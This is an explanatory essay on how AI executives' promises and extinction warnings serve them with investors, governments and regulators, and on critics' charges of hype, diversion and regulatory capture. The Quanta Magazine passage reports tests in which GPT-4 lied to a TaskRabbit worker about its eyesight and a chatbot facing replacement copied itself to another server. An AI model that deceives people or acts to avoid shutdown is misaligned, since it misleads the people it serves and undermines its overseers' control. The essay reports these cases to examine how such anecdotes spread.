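# The "machine god" framing of AI and its uses with investors, governments and regulators

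## What is claimed, by whom and to whom

The "machine god" framing of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of describing AI as a power so great that it will either save or destroy humanity. People who build AI have talked this way since at least the mid-2010s, often about products their own companies sell or hope to sell. Critics argue that such talk attracts capital, wins government support and steers regulation. Others, including many scientists with no AI company to promote, think the danger is real and the warnings are largely right. In mid-2026 The New Republic put the value of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $862 billion and that of its rival Anthropic at close to $1 trillion. Both companies were then also publishing proposals for how governments should regulate AI.

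### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. No test for it is generally accepted, and even a single company may use more than one definition. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to a different definition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI arrives when AI can create $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one definition but not the other, so a chief executive's forecast of AGI within two years is hard to interpret unless the audience knows which definition applies.

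Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, for example by living under machines it cannot overrule. Researchers and executives often express their view of this risk as p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. There is no series of past cases from which to calculate it. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models.

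### The claim in the companies' own texts

OpenAI (2015) made the two-sided claim in its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, writing that it was "hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society" and "equally hard to imagine" how much damage it could do if designed or used badly. The founders also addressed who should build it. Because nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, they argued, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and they hoped OpenAI would grow into that institution.

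When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it was a non-profit with no shares to sell. It told its researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. These facts count against reading the 2015 sentence as a pitch to shareholders. But the announcement was also partly a fund-raising document, in which the founders reported that donors, among them Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion. *The OpenAI Mission*, a later blog post by co-founder Greg Brockman, compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company, with commensurate benefits and risks".

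The best-known warning within this framing is a 22-word sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date for extinction and proposes no policy. The organisers kept it short on purpose. *Statement on AI Risk*, the web page that hosts the sentence, explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern.

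The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers the heads of three frontier AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft and Google. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. Meta's leaders did not sign. Since people with AI models to sell and people without them signed the same statement, its wording alone cannot show why any one of them signed.

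Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the fullest account of the hopeful half. In it he says that most people underestimate both how radical the upside of AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He links the two, because he regards the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future.

The essay is more exact than most writing of its kind. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker would and carry out tasks of hours, days or weeks without supervision. Its owner can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. He then sketched the progress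 it could bring in health, neuroscience, poverty, government and work over the following five to ten years.

He also said such an AI would face limits that a god would not. Experiments on cells and animals cannot be rushed, data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. People and their laws slow things down, and some things are physically impossible. For these reasons, Amodei rejected the idea that the AI would transform the world in seconds or days. He also conceded that everything in the essay could easily be wrong.

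Amodei explained that Anthropic usually talks about AI's risks rather than its benefits partly because companies that dwell on the benefits "can come off like propagandists". He assumed that praising a product sounds like selling it and that warning about it does not. The critics reject this assumption because they think a warning that a product might end the world also advertises its strength.

### The god vocabulary

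Religious language about thinking machines is much older than today's AI companies. Labowe-Stoll's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* traces it from the Victorian logician George Boole, who saw his algebra as a divine call, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who published *God and Golem, Inc.* in 1964. The history ends with Altman, who, according to Labowe-Stoll, told developers in London that work on frontier AI feels like "being on the side of the angels". Musk used the opposite image, "summoning the demon", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) featured as a quotation of the day in *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon*.

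Some executives use this vocabulary to mock their peers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on a podcast that when people in the industry talk about building "this one true AI", it is "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". TribLive reported the remark and noted that Zuckerberg was promoting Meta's own AI at the time. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also complained of AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and called it dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms".

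The phrase "machine god" comes mainly from critics, and nobody has established who coined it. In spring 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* referred to "a future ruled by machine gods" in describing LessWrong, a web forum whose members had worried about AI for years. That October, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described the fear of a "godlike, superintelligent, ungovernable entity" in a New York Times essay, which Schneier republished in *AI Risks*. In April 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on the ideologies behind AGI, from which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the phrase "a superior being akin to a machine-god". Later variants include "digital deities", in Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*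 (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes tech "prophets" who present a "God-like" superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it.

Critics usually make the comparison with religion to explain why people might believe or repeat forecasts about AI. Torres, quoted in The Immanent Frame (2026), traces the belief to atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that traditional religion provides, and who now offer everyone else a "secular religion". Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, adds a financial motive but doesn't treat it as the whole explanation. Twenty years ago the fantasy made little money, Geraci told the Associated Press in a story carried by TribLive, but now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". These explanations leave open whether the forecasts are correct, since a person can hold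 a true belief for a bad reason.

### Three audiences and what each can give

AI companies need capital from investors because training frontier models is expensive. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI is central to their pitch for investment, because it justifies spending today on solutions promised for later. The claim reaches investors through essays and interviews, and more formally through Anthropic's S-1. A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, and must use it to set out the risks of the business for potential buyers.

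Governments can give AI companies contracts, energy for data centres, favourable policy on chips, and protection from foreign rivals. The claim made to them tends to be a security warning. In January 2026, Amodei told US policymakers that a "country of geniuses" might pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Fortune, 2026). *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay containing this warning, opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. By June 2026, Amodei considered the evidence of AI's power and its risks "undeniable", and named one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, as the best example. Schneier and Sanders had pointed out in 2023 that companies can usually avoid oversight and limits on profit more easily when a state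 regards their technology as critical to its defence.

A frontier company may want legislators to pass some rules and not others. Anthropic has asked for laws requiring transparency and for export controls on chips, and in mid-2026 Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block models it judges too risky. Such a rule would restrain Anthropic, but it might burden smaller competitors more if compliance is expensive. Observers could therefore see the proposal as either self-restraint or self-protection.

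Each of the three audiences can hear what a company tells the others, which limits what the company can safely say to any of them. A description of AI that excites an investor may alarm a senator, and a warning meant for the senator may put off customers. A writer for Fortune (2026) argued that Amodei's constant talk of safety implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe, and said that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it reminds passengers of crashes.

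### What a warning can prove

Economists distinguish signals from cheap talk when they assess statements from people with something to gain. A signal is an act that would be too difficult or expensive for a pretender to imitate. Cheap talk proves nothing because it is equally easy for everyone.

Suppose a company gains 10 if its audience believes its technology is strong, and issuing a public warning reduces that gain by 1. A firm with strong technology and a firm with weak technology would both come out 9 ahead by issuing the warning, so both will issue it and the audience cannot tell them apart. Now suppose an outside laboratory offers a demanding test. Passing it would reduce the strong firm's gain by 2, mainly because of the engineers' time it takes. It would reduce the weak firm's gain by 20, because that firm would first have to build what it lacks. The strong firm would gain 8 by taking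 the test and the weak firm would lose 10, so only the strong firm takes it, and the audience can infer from a pass that the firm's technology is strong.

The audience can tell the two firms apart because passing the test costs one more than the other. A high cost alone would not be enough. If talk of danger frightens customers, as the airline comparison suggests, a warning might cost 6 instead of 1. But if it costs every firm 6, every firm still gains 4 by issuing it, and the audience learns nothing about how the firms differ. The value of being believed also matters. If it rises from 10 to 25, the weak firm can pay 20 to pass the test and still gain 5. An act that was convincing when AI companies were small may be less convincing when they are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

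Cheap talk may of course be true. It merely gives the listener no separate reason to think so.

A warning about AI can also convey that the product is powerful and that the speaker is sincere, and these claims need separate evidence. Outside tests can show how powerful the product is, but not what its maker believes. Sacrifices can be evidence of sincerity, such as a researcher giving up a job or a company delaying a product, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2.

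In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Coxon added that this was not a marketing stunt. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) reports that some people called it one anyway, and attributes their reaction to a deep distrust of everyone in the industry. The resignation is fair evidence that Coxon meant the warning, since someone who thought the danger imaginary would have had little reason to give up such a job over it. It is not evidence about whether AI could in fact kill everyone by 2030.

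### Four positions

Some critics regard the claims as a sales pitch and a diversion. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws public attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Others think that large companies use fear to win rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors cannot. Many researchers inside and outside the companies answer that the warnings are sincere and largely right, and that a speaker's financial interest does not make a danger less real. Still others think that an executive can honestly fear the technology and profit from saying so, and that the belief and the profit can strengthen each other.

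## The view that the claims are a sales pitch and a diversion

Almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, named the habit that troubles these critics "criti-hype". In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) considered the growing literature on technology's problems mostly a good thing, but complained that some of its writers accept companies' inflated claims about what their products can do and turn those claims into fears.

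Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who says that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray". If a critic warns that Meta's advertising can make people buy anything, an advertiser who believes the warning has a new reason to pay Meta. A critic who said that the advertisements work only moderately well would do the company more damage. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to talk of AI and extinction. Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024, and NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his complaint that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often choose to study heavily promoted inventions that few people use yet and that currently hurt nobody.

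### The argument in steps

The best-known advocates of this position today are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who argue for it in *The AI Con* (2025). The case below combines their arguments with those of others who share their view.

1. AI companies need investors, customers and governments to believe that their technology is enormously powerful. "What else would all that capital be paying for?" asks Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.
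2. A warning of extinction asserts that power as firmly as a promise of miracles does. To call a system so powerful that it will kill everyone, Bender says in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, "is a way of saying it's very powerful".
3. The power lies in the future and has no agreed definition, so the failures of present systems do not count against it. It can therefore take what the AI Now Institute calls "default priority over other means, and indeed, all other ends".
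4. Attention to a future catastrophe comes at the expense of harms that AI is doing now. For Bender and Hanna, talk of p(doom) is "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios".
5. Promises and warnings therefore both serve the companies, and a critic who repeats the warnings serves them too, even while trying to restrain them.

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, puts the second step more drily, saying that an AI that can wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. The first four steps could be true even if no executive lied. But the argument also depends on investors paying more after hearing a warning and the public worrying less about present harms, and reasoning alone cannot establish either.

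### How an undefined goal comes to outrank the rest

The AI Now Institute's 2025 chapter on AGI calls it "the argument to end all other arguments". An ordinary project competes with others for money, and its backers have to explain what it will deliver. Backers of a technology that might one day solve every problem can avoid that comparison, because money spent on anything else can look like a delay to the solution.

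The chapter's main example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of finding an answer. The institute objects that this leaves out the political side of the problem, including international cooperation and help for people who have lost their homes. It adds that sellers of earlier technical fixes at least had to show how their product would solve the problem, while sellers of AGI need only assert that everything will change.

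The claim that AGI is inevitable also gives governments a reason to let companies race to build it, since if one fails, another will supposedly succeed. Meanwhile, existing systems affect their citizens. The claim also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought against facial recognition in classrooms. In forecasts of a great transformation, they appear as people it will affect or harm, while engineers become authorities on medicine and schooling.

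The institute finds a precedent in the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money in the 1980s. Its promoters cited new military powers, fear of Japanese dominance and opportunities for business. The programme failed to meet its own goals, and the institute notes that, like current AI, it relied on adding computing power and data. The sales talk is closely similar, but a programme that failed forty years ago offers little guidance on whether the technology will disappoint again.

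The institute calls promises and warnings about AI "twin myths" and gives several reasons for thinking they have the same effect. Both describe flawed systems as all-powerful. Warnings also feed the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China, which the institute believes is behind increasingly aggressive export controls. They make people curious about the technology, much as trying to suppress a photograph makes it famous. And they reduce a broad debate about AI to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

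A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues more narrowly that AGI is prone to hype because it is so poorly defined, and that it is a thought exercise that distracts researchers and policymakers from goals they could reach soon.

The charge of treating AGI as inevitable fits the companies better than it fits the people who want to stop them, because someone who campaigns for a halt to AGI evidently thinks governments can prevent it. The institute may still be right that these campaigners' warnings speed the industry along, but that would be an unintended effect.

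### Doom as a form of hype

*The AI Con* opens at a forum that Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, held in late 2023. Schumer asked the researchers, executives and campaigners there for their p(doom) and their "p(hope)". The answers reportedly ran from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think that the notation makes numbers "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact" look scientific, and that it appeals partly because it lets powerful people imagine themselves as humanity's rescuers.

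Critics who hold this view point out that p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, leaves out harms that are already happening. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a thief. Three years later the city's police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. Teenagers also use image generators to make fake pornography of their classmates.

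In the KQED interview, Bender argues that "boosters" and "doomers" both say AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will solve all our problems or kill us all. She also describes two habits of speech that keep the hype going. One is the "citation to the future", in which a seller answers a complaint about today's product by describing tomorrow's. Car dealers don't sell a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by pointing out that a later model will get 50. The other is to make the machine the subject of the sentence. For example, "AI needs lots of data" hides the people who decided to collect the data and makes the system sound more impressive.

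These critics distrust even the name of the field. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, and in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) she says it now means "venture capitalists, please give us money". The history is accurate but proves little, since scientists often name new fields when they apply for money to study them. Religion News Service quotes a more telling passage of *The AI Con*, according to which nearly all doomers regard AI development as a net good and many have built careers on it. If so, many of the warnings come from people who want the work to continue.

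Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces two frightening stories to their sources. In one, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a captcha (the puzzle that websites use to keep out robots), had hired a person through the TaskRabbit website to solve it and lied about having poor eyesight. The transcripts show that researchers at the Alignment Research Center had told the model to hire someone and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and prompted it when it lost track of the task. OpenAI's system card, the document in which a company reports a model's training and failures, left out the prompts and the help.

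The other story came from Geoffrey Hinton, who told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". In the transcripts the magazine examined, testers had told the model to pursue a goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email describing how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic system card.

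These cases are good evidence for one part of the critics' account. A company publishes an alarming anecdote, an eminent person repeats it without the context, and the company gets what the magazine calls "the best advertising money can't buy". But the magazine only guesses at the motive, and a company that published no such tests would be accused of playing down the danger. The prompts also don't explain everything, because GPT-4 made up the excuse about its eyesight. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the source of much of the essay's scepticism, warned that if such systems had access to a person's bank account, then "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects".

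### The quarrel over Bernie Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont is a difficult case for this position because nobody suspects him of wanting to help AI companies. In March 2026 he released a video interview with Anthropic's Claude about privacy. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, accepted that privacy was a real problem but wrote that "at this point, Bernie’s job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic". Sanders then hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026), Gebru criticised him on 12 May for adopting doomers' views, and argued that presenting AI as a god or a devil markets the companies that say they are building one.

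Bender and Hanna (2026) also devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to the panel. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objected to the panel's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. In arguments about nuclear weapons, she said, everyone understands that people decide how many to build and when to use them. She argued that the panel had located the danger in the machine and so obscured the people who build it, deploy it and profit from it. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing.

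The clip that they played only partly supports Maréchal. In it Sanders says that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" are building "a runaway train with no brakes", which blames people rather than the technology. But the complaint about emphasis is still valid. Maréchal contrasted the panel with an earlier event at which, in her view, Sanders and union leaders had described the threat to workers very well.

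In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer places Sanders among policymakers who are "critics, not skeptics". A report from Sanders's office had warned that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years, a figure based mainly on ChatGPT's assessments of job descriptions. Scherer argues that accepting the premise that AI is about to transform the world narrows the debate to the policies that follow from it, and that this favours the industry. He would rather legislators worry about a crash in AI investment.

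Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that on 3 September Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause in advanced AI development. If warnings of doom were merely advertising, it is odd that a politician who believed them would try to outlaw the product. Gebru's supporters can answer that a bill does the companies no harm until it passes, and that meanwhile a hostile senator has confirmed how powerful their technology is. That reply is fair, but if even a proposed ban counts as promotion, it is hard to say what kind of warning would count against the theory. A ban that became law surely would, since it would close the business that the warning supposedly promotes.

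The critics have not softened their view. After the US elections of November 2026, in which voters rejected many supporters of the industry, Bender and Hanna's podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* accused leading Democrats of moving closer to both technology companies and "AI safety" grifters.

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, reaches a similar conclusion from a different political position. The subtitle of Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". The project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), which introduced an earlier version, says Mueller finds that doom scenarios rest on three connected fallacies. Two are the idea that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's and the habit of attributing human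 traits to machines.

Mueller worries that the myth will lead governments to regulate too much and centralise control over computing, while the AI Now Institute worries that it gives them an excuse to do too little. Each could be right about some governments, but they cannot both be right about the usual effect. Showing that a claim is false does not show whom it helps, so their disagreement is a reason to examine what governments have done after hearing the warnings.

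### The comparison with tobacco

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives have found a new way to avoid regulation of present harms, as cigarette companies once sought to do. According to Kayser-Bril, the executives point to a future harm so large that present ones look small, and then offer themselves as the only people able to control it. Cigarette makers had said that the evidence of present harm was too weak to justify regulation. When the heads of several American cigarette companies met in December 1953 to discuss the growing evidence against smoking, they decided to ask for more research and avoid attacking the findings directly.

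Kayser-Bril, who heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, says that before 2023, official documents on AI risk, such as a US government one from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021, never listed the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that the Center for AI Safety had published in May, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

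The comparison with tobacco companies is strongest on delay. A smoker with lung cancer could bring evidence to court, which the companies then had to dispute, but nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. If a regulator comes to think of "AI risk" mainly as extinction, a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm is no longer an obvious example of the problem. Some technology companies also still use the older method of disputing the evidence. Kayser-Bril notes that in a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

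The tobacco comparison has other weaknesses. Cigarette makers denied that their product killed people, whereas AI executives say that theirs might. Opponents can quote such admissions, as Sanders did when he told viewers at his panel that the builders themselves admit they do not understand how AI works. Kayser-Bril also attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although many of its signers had no AI company to protect.

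He emphasizes that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023, among them Elon Musk, did not observe one themselves. This counts against them, but it is weaker evidence of a trick than it appears, because a company can sincerely want all its rivals to stop and still refuse to stop alone. The warning preceded the retreat on the AI Act, but there is no evidence that it caused the retreat.

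There is also no known equivalent of the Plaza Hotel meeting. Kayser-Bril raises the possibility of a secret meeting in the spring of 2023 but thinks it unlikely. He supposes that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to grasp than statistical bias. This claim is more modest than the comparison suggests, and more believable. Executives could have kept telling the story for that reason whether or not they believed it.

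### False, insincere or useful

Critics of the machine-god framing often argue together that its claims are false, that the people making them do not believe them, and that those people benefit from them. Private messages that contradicted a public warning would support the charge of insincerity, but they would not show that the warning was false. Showing that people benefit from the claims requires evidence that the claims brought in money, led to favourable laws or drew attention away from other issues.

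The third charge can be true even if the other two are false. A firm that sells explosives might print on every crate that one stick can bring down a house. The warning is true, and the owner believes it enough to keep the family away from the warehouse. A quarry manager who reads the warning concludes that the product works and orders more, so it has increased sales even though nobody has lied or made a mistake.

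Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but says that the warnings of Dario Amodei and of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, are part of the sales effort, "intentional or not". Bender and Hanna take a similar view. They allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but say what matters is that they can sell the product that way. This concession is hard to reconcile with words such as "con" and "ruse", which imply that someone is knowingly deceiving others.

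The charge that the claims are false has held up worst, at least where it relies on the systems being weak. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review on the Substack blog Bentham's Newsletter, says that the book's description of AI would have been accurate in 2020. On their podcast in May 2026, Bender and Hanna discussed results from SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems. Anthropic's Claude 2 had solved about 2% of them in late 2023, and its Claude Mythos Preview now solved 93.9%. Hanna replied that little can be learned from such tests about work in the real world, and Bender that the answers might have been in the training data. Both objections are reasonable for any single test, but they are not enough to support the view that AI is mostly useless. Still, the ability to repair software does not imply the ability to exterminate people, so a critic can accept that AI has improved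 and reject the forecast of extermination.

Critics who fall back on arguing only that the warnings are useful to companies, however, weaken the charge of diversion. The warnings are a diversion only if they draw attention away from where it belongs, and that depends on how great the danger is. If there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone, people who attend to it are not being distracted, however much a company gains from their alarm. The critics then have to show that present harms lose out as a result, and that governments could not deal with both.

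The fact that companies benefit from warning of extinction also doesn't show that they do it for that reason. To show that they warn for financial gain, a critic would want evidence that the warnings change with the companies' financial interests, for instance by becoming more prominent before a sale of shares or less prominent when they begin to drive customers away.

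## The view that fear is used to win rules that protect large companies

Milton Mueller worries that the myth of AGI will lead governments to regulate too much. This worry is common among people who invest in AI start-ups, sell chips or publish open models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download. They argue that exaggerated fear produces expensive rules, which the largest companies can best afford to follow. A company that already leads the market might therefore welcome a law that appears to restrain it. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain.

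### Why a company might want regulation

The argument usually starts from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Many scholars at the time assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's paper.

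Stigler thought that industries with political power would usually rather have rules that keep competitors out than money from the government. American quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been as happy with half that sum in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. Stigler also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries, Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

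The theory is broader than Stigler's evidence supports. A reassessment in ProMarket, fifty years later, criticizes him for relying on two short case studies with simple statistics and for writing about "the industry" as if all its firms wanted the same rules. By the early 1980s, the United States had abolished much of the airline and trucking regulation that was supposed to benefit established firms. The reassessment still credits Stigler with showing how much businesses influence the rules that govern them.

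Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a rule that benefits a few firms can win public support. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared losing them. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, because they then have no legal competition. Baptists campaign for the same laws on moral grounds and give politicians a respectable reason to pass them. The two groups don't need to work together, and the Baptists may be right that alcohol is harmful.

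Yandle reported in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that scholars had since used the theory to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. That range is partly a weakness, because almost every rule makes money for somebody. Finding a firm that profits from a rule does not show that the firm brought it about, or that the rule is bad.

### What a fixed cost does, and what an exemption changes

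Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run safety tests and file reports, and this costs each developer $20 million a year regardless of size. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller firm would probably have to close or sell itself.

The law also costs the large firm $20 million, so the firm comes out ahead only if weaker competition is worth more than that to it. Suppose it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit. If the small firm closed and all its customers moved to the large one, the large firm would gain $50 million in sales and $10 million in profit, half the cost of the law. To come out ahead, it would have to win the customers of more than two such firms, or stop one that would have grown much bigger. The law would not protect it from a rival of its own size. A frontier company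 therefore has a strong motive to seek such a law only if it is seriously worried about start-ups or free models.

Now suppose that legislators exempt every developer with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0 |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0 |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
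| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The small firm now pays nothing, and the law slightly favours it over the giant. But a firm that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue earns only $4 million more in profit, at the same 20% margin, and must spend $20 million on compliance. Its profit would not recover until its revenue reached $590 million. Stigler expected industries to seek rules that slow the growth of new firms, and a sharp threshold can do that even if legislators meant it to help those firms. Requirements that increase gradually with a firm's size would avoid most of the problem.

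Stigler's own figures suggest that legislators often favour small firms. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Anyone who accuses a large AI company of using regulation to crush start-ups should therefore check whether the law it supports applies to start-ups.

An exemption would be less useful to start-ups that depend on open models. A start-up that adapts a free model from Meta might have no obligations under the law, but it would lose access to later versions if Meta stopped publishing them because of the law.

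### The accusations of 2023

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to AI a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money in a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source software.

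Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks turned the law to their own advantage, and points out that they are now much larger. Their growth is weak evidence by itself, because they might have grown as much without the law.

Andreessen also counts as a probable bootlegger anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic". One of the links he gives for this leads to work at Stanford. The writer Alan Jacobs objected, in notes on the essay, that this work found many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern. If being paid makes a person's opinion suspect, Andreessen's is suspect too. In the version of the essay published by his firm, a16z, he ends by saying that he and the firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI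 engineers as they can.

Andreessen rejects only the fearful half of the machine-god framing. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill us "a superstitious handwave", but he also says AI may save the world and is quite possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created. He then urges the United States to beat China to it. Investors and governments have as much reason to respond to these claims as to a warning, and the claims deserve the same scrutiny.

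In a post on 29 October 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research, which puts the two researchers in the role of Yandle's Baptists. He warned that if regulation ended open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet".

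Meta was publishing its models openly at the time, so rules against open models would have hurt it more than its rivals. But some people who wanted such rules had no competing model to protect. Fortune (2023) quoted Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a longtime critic of Meta's social networks, who thought it "completely irresponsible" to release these models to the public without guardrails.

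Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught Altman, made a similar accusation that month. According to Business Insider, he told an Australian newspaper that the largest technology firms were spreading the fear of extinction, which he called a "bad idea", to win strict rules that would shut out competitors. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he compared AI to electricity, which has a very wide range of uses, and complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Later, in his newsletter, The Batch, he wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including developers of open models.

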